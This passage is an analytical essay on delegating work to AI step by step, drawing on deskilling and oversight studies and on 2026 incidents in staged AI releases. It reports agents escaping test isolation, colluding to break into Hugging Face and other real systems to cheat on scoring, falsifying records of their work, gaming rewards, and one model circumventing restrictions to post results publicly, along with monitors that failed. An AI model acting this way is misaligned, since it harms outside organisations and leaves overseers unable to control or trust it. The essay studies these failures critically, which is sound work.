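But a display that makes a change seem larger does not necessarily make people judge it more accurately. Whether a box gets a tick or a cross depends on where someone sets the cut-off. If the standard is too easy, the office can lose most of its ability to cope and still get a tick every quarter, just as a lake in a very cold place still freezes every year as the winters warm. If it is too strict, two crosses caused by a flu outbreak will look like a collapse. The manager would do best to keep both records, using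 the boxes to get the board's attention and the hours to show how much has changed.

### From an hour in a laboratory to ten years in an office

A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of gradualness by bringing two groups to the same end point, one gradually and the other abruptly. This comparison is almost never possible in real organisations. But laboratory tasks leave out most of what would make gradual delegation safe or dangerous. Some of these omissions make it look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous.

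Some features of these experiments probably make people look more alert than they would be at work. A participant can still remember an honest estimate from ten minutes ago, while in a company the person who remembers how things began may have left. Köbis, the lead author of the bribery experiments, thinks people may be especially reluctant to commit several corrupt acts in quick succession, so steps a year apart might meet less resistance than steps a minute apart.

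The experiments also omit checks that people have at work, which makes their judgement look worse. Gino and Bazerman's participants worked alone, without notes, and could not ask anyone to count the pennies. Companies have auditors, written records, and suppliers who call when they haven't been paid. A board can look up last year's figures. These arrangements exist partly because individual judgement drifts, and experiments on individuals show little about how well the arrangements work.

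The experiments also didn't include competition. No participant felt pressure to sign off on a false estimate because a rival was already doing so. According to Kulveit and colleagues, that kind of pressure drives gradual disempowerment.

None of these experiments involved handing decisions to an AI system, and there seems to be no published experiment that applies Gino and Bazerman's approach to delegation. One would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask people to supervise an AI assistant that handles a company's payments, and raise its authority either in twenty small steps or in one jump. Both groups would finish with the same assistant, with the same powers and making the same mistakes. The researchers would then count how many mistakes each group caught and how many people asked to take some authority back, and test whether they could still do the work when the assistant failed.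 Researchers would learn much more about offices from a version that ran for several months, with some supervisors replaced halfway through, than from one that ended after an hour.

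## Field studies of work handed to machines by degrees

Researchers have measured how well doctors, programmers and drivers still do work they have partly handed to machines, and how closely they watch the machines. These studies can show whether people remain able to notice the machine's mistakes and do the job without it, which delegating in small steps depends on. They can't show whether small steps are better or worse than large ones, because nobody randomly assigned these people to a slow or a sudden handover.

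### Doctors looking for polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some hospitals now use AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. This is a mild form of delegation, since the doctor still handles the instrument and decides what to remove.

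Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after, when the doctors were using AI on other patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If AI caused the whole fall, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

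The study has no control group, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The two sets of examinations took place at different times of year, and the patients examined without AI after its arrival may have differed from earlier patients. The fall remained after adjustment for measured differences, but unmeasured differences could still have contributed to it. The fall was also surprisingly fast if the doctors were forgetting how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have searched less carefully. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance over the screen when AI is marking it for them.

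A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't need a laboratory report.

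| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the system. Their 36.3% detection rate in the final examinations, after they stopped using it, mostly reflects which doctors did those examinations rather than a lasting gain, since three doctors with fairly low rates did only 56 of the 476. When the analysis adjusts for differences between doctors, the rates before and after they used the system are almost the same. Individually, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

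Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers tested them without it, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely. A loss that appears while people use a system and fades when they stop would fit both results and be good news for reversibility.

The Norwegian result is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The system had no measurable benefit for the experienced doctors even while it was on, and some doctors disliked its sound signal, so the doctors may have relied on it too little to lose much skill. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. On average, only about ten months separated their first phase from their third. The payments manager could reasonably conclude that her clerks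 will get their skill back after a few months of light use, but the trial doesn't show whether they would after five years.

### Programmers learning something new

The Polish doctors at least knew the job before they started using AI. A clerk who joins the payments office at step 3 will have to spot the system's mistakes despite never having paid a bill without it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a skill while an AI helps them use it. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

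The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The paper reports this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor most needs. The programmers with AI had also practiced this less, since the typical one ran into one error during the tasks, while the typical programmer without AI ran into three and had to work out what had gone wrong.

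The assisted group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes putting questions to the assistant. How they used it made a large difference:

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
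| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The four people in the second row delegated incrementally within half an hour. They began with one or two questions, ended by having the assistant write everything, and learned almost nothing from the second task. But the group was small, and nobody told them to work that way. Perhaps the programmers who gave up on the second task would have found it hard anyway.

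Other trials support the idea that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the scores of 211 people on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. The people who gained had mostly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, help lowered later performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, and the decline was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In each case the participants chose how to use the assistant, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the table.

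Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour, and participants earned a flat fee whether or not they learned anything. A programmer who will need Trio at work next month has more reason to ask why the code works, but also has a deadline. The pilot studies give some idea of how people behave when only finishing the work counts. In the first pilot, about 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite stricter warnings.

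All this fits the assumption in Huang and Vishnoi's model that people build skill through practice and miss that practice when they delegate. It also suggests an easy precaution that their main model leaves out. The manager could require new clerks to explain a sample of the system's drafts, or to prepare some payments themselves before seeing its version.

### Approving more and interrupting more

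A person with the skill to catch a mistake may not be looking when it happens. The largest body of data on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Its product Claude Code is an agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files and running commands, as well as answering questions. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could turn the requests off.

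Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops) that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%.

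Anthropic interprets the difference between new and experienced users as a change in how they supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. On this interpretation, experienced users supervise as much as before but focus their attention better, as an experienced manager does with a competent employee.

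The less comfortable reading is that experienced users supervise less. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, summed up the same data by saying that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Someone who approves each action has at least had the chance to see it, but the data don't show whether someone who interrupts 9% of turns was watching the 91% she let finish.

The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous. Experienced users probably take on harder work, and people interrupt more on harder tasks whatever their experience. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. Across all users, only about a third supplied missing information or corrected something, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Finally, the people with 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, so if users who had bad experiences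 left early, the remaining group would look more trusting even if no individual had changed.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the company sells more when customers trust its agents with longer jobs. It used Claude to classify the conversations, and privacy rules kept its researchers from reading them to check the results, though they compared the classifications with internal data where they could. The company lists most of these limits itself. Some of its figures are also consistent with gradual delegation being a trap. Among business customers who build their own agents on its models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones.

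The share of real mistakes that people catch would decide between the two readings, and a later experiment measured something close to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's actions one at a time. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

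These testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than real users. The company also published the result to support its decision to replace most approvals with an automatic check. Even so, a catch rate of one in seven is very low, and planting a known fault tests supervision much better than counting interruptions does.

The experiment changes the argument over the earlier data, because if people who approve every action catch so little, experienced users give up less than it seems when they stop doing so. But this supports only half of Anthropic's reading. Nobody has run the same test on people who monitor an agent and interrupt it, and they might catch more or nothing at all.

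Approval rates in Claude Code expose a weakness in the argument that small steps let people watch each one. Users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, which is partly justified because most of those actions are harmless. But they reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work. They may often do so as a matter of taste and not because the plan is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. As in the bribery experiments, people seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. Requiring approval for every step can therefore make oversight a formality, as when a clerk has to approve 300 payments a day.

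Some users go further and give the agent standing permission to run certain commands without asking again. Many of them allow anything written in Python, for example. Because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, this permits nearly everything, even though it sounds narrow.

### Two ways to hand over driving

Car makers have tried two ways to automate driving gradually. In one, the machine does a growing share of the driving while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. In the other, the machine does all the driving from the start, but only in a small area, which the company then enlarges.

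In 2012, Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on the freeway part of their commute. The employees had to promise in writing to pay attention the whole time, and they knew that cameras were recording them. According to the October 2015 monthly report of Google's self-driving car project, one man turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, told Reuters in 2017 that others had napped or put on makeup. He said that people found it hard to take over because they no longer knew what was going on around the car. Google gave up the highway assistant and decided to build a car that would never need a person to take over.

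The employees became inattentive because the system worked well. A car that drifted out of its lane every few minutes would have kept them alert. As the system improves, the driver has less to do, and when she is needed she has had less practice and less warning.

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, closed its main investigation of the system in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside about half, many because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving.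 Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks, but further crashes followed, and NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked.

These counts show that many drivers failed to supervise the system, which was the one job it left them. Because they are not rates, they don't show whether drivers crash more often per mile with Autopilot than without it, a question outside the investigation's scope.

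Google's project became the company Waymo, which took the second route. In 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. It later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities, but did not carry the public on freeways until late 2025.

Waymo's figures up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. Its researchers estimate the human figure from police records of crashes in the same cities, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since busy streets have more crashes per mile. They also raise the human figure for minor crashes, because people don't report all of them to the police, whereas Waymo has to report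 its own. The Waymo total includes crashes that were another driver's fault.

Waymo made the comparison itself, although the crash reports behind it are public. The adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate, which matters for minor injuries but hardly at all for serious ones. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would compare better. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each traffic death. But a 91% reduction is far too large for any of these points to explain.

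Expanding the service area still causes new problems. In 2025, school officials in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, even after an update meant to prevent it. A small service area also doesn't guarantee that the operator is candid. After a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, California suspended the company's permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. The suspension came about three weeks after the crash. California could act that quickly because the cars ran under a permit in one place and nobody depended on them yet.

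Waymo's route alone does not explain its record, because its cars also carry more sensors than Tesla's, and it spent years testing them with trained drivers at the wheel before it took the drivers out. Waymo therefore also relied on people to watch a machine, but those people were professionals, and it did not make its passengers responsible for noticing an imminent crash.

### Which quantity should grow slowly

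Tesla and Waymo both handed driving to machines a little at a time. Tesla automated more and more of each journey, leaving drivers with the part people do worst, while Waymo's cars drove whole journeys in a growing number of places.

The payments manager has the same choice. At step 2 she let the system draft every payment and had the clerks check fewer of them. She could instead have given it all the bills from 20 of her 100 suppliers, with a daily limit on the total, while the clerks kept practising the whole job by paying the other 80 by hand. If she picked the 20 at random, she could also compare the system's errors with the clerks' errors in the same month, a comparison the Polish study lacked. Taking the work back would mean adding 20 suppliers to a job the clerks were already doing.

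Under this arrangement, nobody would stop a wrong payment to those 20 suppliers before it went out, so the daily limit has to be an amount the company can afford to lose. The advantage also shrinks as the system takes on more suppliers. With 95 on the system, the clerks would be practising on only five. The Polish doctors, who switched between working with and without AI, may have got worse at working without it within three months. The manager might therefore do better to keep some clerks off the system entirely than to have everyone do a little of both.

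Gradual delegation works only for tasks whose results somebody can check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists properties that should govern how much freedom an AI system gets, including how serious a failure would be, how easily people can verify the result, and whether they can undo it. A crash or a payment to the wrong account is easy to recognise, but a poor choice of supplier is not, so a manager could widen the system's control over routine bills fairly fast but should be much slower to let it choose suppliers.

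Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of span of control from the study of organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. They ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without tiring or making too many errors. The tests with planted commands suggest that the number of decisions per person matters too, and that it can become too large within a single session. The manager would therefore need to limit both how much the system may do and how much she asks each clerk to check. If the volume of payments doubles and the number of clerks stays the same, supervision gets worse even though nobody has given the system any new authority.

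## What staged release of AI systems has caught and missed

Waymo could expand city by city because it could count the crashes in each one. Companies that release AI models in stages have no measure that clear, so they have to detect problems in other ways. Small steps work when harm appears soon, each step can do only limited harm, people respond before the next step, they can undo the step, and its lessons apply to later ones. Since 2019, developers have published enough about their own releases and failures to compare the record with these five conditions.

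### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full model because it feared misuse. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied whether readers believed the text and whether software could detect it. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

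OpenAI had a good reason to go slowly, because it was publishing the model's files, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. In Gans's model, this is the situation in which a partial step makes sense. Many academics still thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI could also learn only so much from the delay. A few months without incident with a weak version are poor evidence about a strong one, and two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model by August.

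In 2025, OpenAI made a case for iterative deployment that described its caution over GPT-2 as suited to a world in which AI arrives suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply that OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said that nobody involved had based the decision on expecting a sudden leap.

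The release dates support Brundage. His other complaint matters more because it concerns future releases. He thought OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that it would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Under such a rule, a harm that takes a year to appear would never delay a release, because there would be no evidence of it when the company made its decision.

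Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's new systems may differ greatly from their predecessors.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn and brought back

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model flattering them and praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

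According to OpenAI, the update had looked good in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers had said the model's manner felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and released the update anyway. It had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which has the flaw Wentworth described in training on people's approval. The trial had the same weakness because it measured whether users liked the model. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch.

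This correction went about as well as one can, because the harm showed within days and OpenAI still had the old version. But the harm showed quickly because the flattery was absurd, and users might have put up with milder flattery for months. The change was also small only in a technical sense, since hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users were upset. Some had built their working habits around the old model, and others had come to treat it as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. In January 2026, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and in February the company retired it from ChatGPT.

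OpenAI could switch off either version in minutes. But people had used GPT-4o for 15 months and the April update for only a few days, so hardly anyone had time to become dependent on the update. The payments office could not go back once its clerks had left, whereas OpenAI still had an alternative that its customers no longer wanted to use.

Bringing GPT-4o back may have been right, since people who preferred it had told OpenAI something its tests had missed. A six-month wait does little harm if the old model is merely outdated. The same wait would be far worse if the company had discovered that the model was dangerous, and attached users might protest just as loudly in that case.

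### A problem caught in internal use

A developer can also let a few employees use a model before releasing it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a trial with a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying, and OpenAI's pre-release tests had not covered this persistence.

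In one case, the model was working on a public contest in training small language models. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour getting past its restrictions and posted the results on a public website, as the contest's rules asked. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited the model's method. Nobody minded much that a better training method had leaked, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to take back a stolen password.

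OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also replaced a safeguard that judged one action at a time with a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can stop it. OpenAI had found that every action in a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved, which is the sorites worry within a single task. When it reran some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only minor cases. OpenAI then restored limited access.

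The case meets most of the five conditions, but all the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company gave no dates for the failures or the pause, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it reacted. It published this account on July 20, 2026, the same day its investigators established that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company.

### The Hugging Face breach

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computer systems to learn what safeguards it needs. For these tests, they usually switch off some safeguards and isolate the model from the internet. In July 2026, this isolation failed at OpenAI, and its agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

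OpenAI invited researchers from two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and many had tasks impossible to do honestly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's internal systems.

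OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios together give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some agents reaching the internet | The team's observation does not reach the leaders who later handle the July outage |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
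| July 4–8 | Agents overload and disable an internal service | Security staff rebuild it and OpenAI resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | None from OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack | OpenAI does not yet know that its agents are responsible |
| July 19–20 | A security tool raises another alert | OpenAI starts stopping the tests and traces the attack to its agents |

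*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

Signs of the problem appeared early enough to act on. About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the alert that led OpenAI to the attack, and in that time employees twice dealt with part of the problem and let testing continue. The staff who rebuilt the broken service fixed what they could see but did not understand that agents had been cooperating through it, and the agents were online again the day the service returned.

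OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying what the agents had done.

Training may also have encouraged AI agents to probe the computers around them when their proper tools failed. Agents did this increasingly over one training run, and in some cases the training process rewarded them for it. Developers who learn from results can correct only the problems their scoring detects.

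METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident. To read more than a thousand very long records, they relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents whose work was recorded had falsified some of what they appeared to have done. These falsifications were small, but anyone who supervises an agent by reading its records needs them to be accurate.

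OpenAI quarantined the model most responsible, isolated its tests more strictly and extended its monitoring to them. Staff now have 30 minutes after one of the most severe alerts to establish that it is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule requires staff to justify continuing, as Brundage wanted, at least for these alerts.

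### What Anthropic found when it looked

On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

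Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. It is as if the payments office tested a new version of its system on the company's real bank account while everyone believed it was a copy, so no clerk watched the payments.

The model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the library's own security checks removed it.

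Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began and notified the victims within a week. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected in a letter to the company that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

Later findings strengthened his point. The search had overlooked some test records, and when Anthropic gathered them for METR in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, covering far more than cybersecurity tests, and found no other incidents as serious.

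It also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had attributed them mainly to a faulty setup, since the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. Its later assessment concludes that the models tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their task recklessly. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor it has since built would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

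These dates matter for the models in which an absence of reported incidents counts as evidence of safety. Someone who watched Anthropic's tests from January to July would have seen no reported incidents for six months and felt steadily safer, although the first break-in had already happened. There were no reports mostly because so little checking was being done.

Anthropic caught some problems early. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the company noticed a model in training learning to game its rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy, a way to undo a step completely while losing little work. By spring, however, its staff were producing training tasks faster than they could check them. In April, the company froze changes to those tasks for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them.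 Its reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic's safeguards on its public product did not always extend to its other uses of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors' conversations lacked the filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons for eleven months, until April 2026. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from very low to low.

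### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

On June 18, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face breach. The company told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a publicly listed address. OpenAI says the model was being evaluated and accessed no personal health records.

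Of the 84 days, OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the access and then between ten days and about six weeks to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand the facts before reporting it, and apologised. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

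The case for small steps usually depends on whoever notices a problem also being able to fix it. Here OpenAI could change its models, but only the government could secure its website, and for at least ten days OpenAI knew about the problem and the government did not. During that time the government couldn't complain, as an unpaid supplier can to a payments manager, because it didn't know about the intrusion.

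OpenAI now says it will notify affected organisations immediately. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. That number may grow as it continues its search for others, which goes back to November 2025 and costs more than $500,000 a day.

### The pauses

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, the second such pause disclosed by a leading AI company (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until its partners agreed to new rules. These included sealing tests off properly, checking that each task was possible, and telling the model which systems it was allowed to attack.

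These pauses show that companies in a fierce race can stop for a while, at what OpenAI calls significant cost, but not that one company could stop for a year while its rivals carried on. The two companies paused at about the same time, each chose its own terms, and most of Anthropic's paused training had resumed by the end of August. OpenAI wrote on August 26 that its largest run was still on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs.

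OpenAI was slowly resuming some of its other research under stricter rules. Automated monitors now have to read a model's written reasoning whenever it uses tools in training or testing, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. The rule covers all tool use by models in the class of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released and which it thought might have critical hacking capabilities.

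Axios reported the same day that OpenAI was also delaying Astra's release while it re-evaluated its safety practices. Staged release is meant to allow this kind of delay before the public has the model, but the re-evaluation came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

### Survivable failures or late discoveries

Supporters of small steps can fairly say that the failures were survivable and that people learned from them. Nobody has reported a death or the collapse of an essential service. OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor tests that they previously ran unmonitored, and they built those safeguards in response to failures their earlier tests had not anticipated. One company's admission also prompted another to search its own records, which is close to how Wildavsky thought a society of many experimenters would learn.

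There is some evidence that newer models behave better. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But 30% is still high, and Anthropic is wary of drawing conclusions about the real world from a simulation.

Critics can reply that the developers had not limited the harm in advance, and that the damage was small mainly because of what the agents happened to be doing. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. Agents with the same access that were trying to destroy data could have done much more damage, and OpenAI had no working barrier that would have stopped them.

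The way these incidents came to light also supports the critics. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and found the fourth while preparing records for outside investigators. A retrospective search uncovered the Medicare access. Meanwhile, both companies went on building more capable models. There are probably other cases, since METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

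The critics have the stronger argument about the summer of 2026, mostly because the failures happened during training and testing. When OpenAI released the flattering update, millions of users were in effect checking it. Far fewer people are watching during training and testing, and developers have deliberately removed some of the safeguards. They treated this stage as preparation for the first step, but it was already a step with real consequences. Widening access carefully from employees to customers does little about harm that a model causes before any of them use it.

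OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is the best reason to expect improvement. The company now expects staff to settle a severe alert or pause the activity within half an hour, after taking about eight weeks to act properly on what its team saw in May. If companies can respond that fast, small steps will be much safer than in the first half of 2026. But the rule helps only when a monitor raises an alert, and one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

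| Case | Harm showed soon | Harm was bounded | Response outpaced next step | Step could be undone | Lessons carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No clear harm appeared | Probably | Yes | No | Disputed |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Within days | Loosely | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Attachment to GPT-4o | Only on removal | Unclear | No | Six months later | Partly |
| Long-running model, 2026 | Apparently | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Not to all tests |
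| Hugging Face breach | Signs in May, action in July | By luck | No | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Up to seven months late | By luck | No | Partly | Late |
| Medicare access | At least six weeks late | By luck | No | No | On notification |
| Anthropic's February rollback | Within days | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

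## Whether fixed limits are arbitrary, costly and short-lived

OpenAI and Anthropic had not limited in advance what their test agents could damage, and the damage stayed small mostly by luck. Fixed limits are meant to keep damage small without relying on luck. Critics reply that the limits could just as well be set elsewhere, that they block harmless actions while allowing harmful ones, and that people drop them once keeping them means giving something up.

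### Why stop there?

Requiring a signature for a payment of $10,010 but not for one of $9,990 looks arbitrary, because the larger payment is no more dangerous. Defenders of fixed limits can accept this, but they argue that a limit can be useful even if the risk is the same just above and just below it, as long as everyone can see where the limit is.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic reason in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person expected the other to think of noon, although 12:10 would have worked just as well. Such an option is now called a focal point. Two armies that distrust each other may stop at a river because neither can think of another stopping place that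 the other would recognise.

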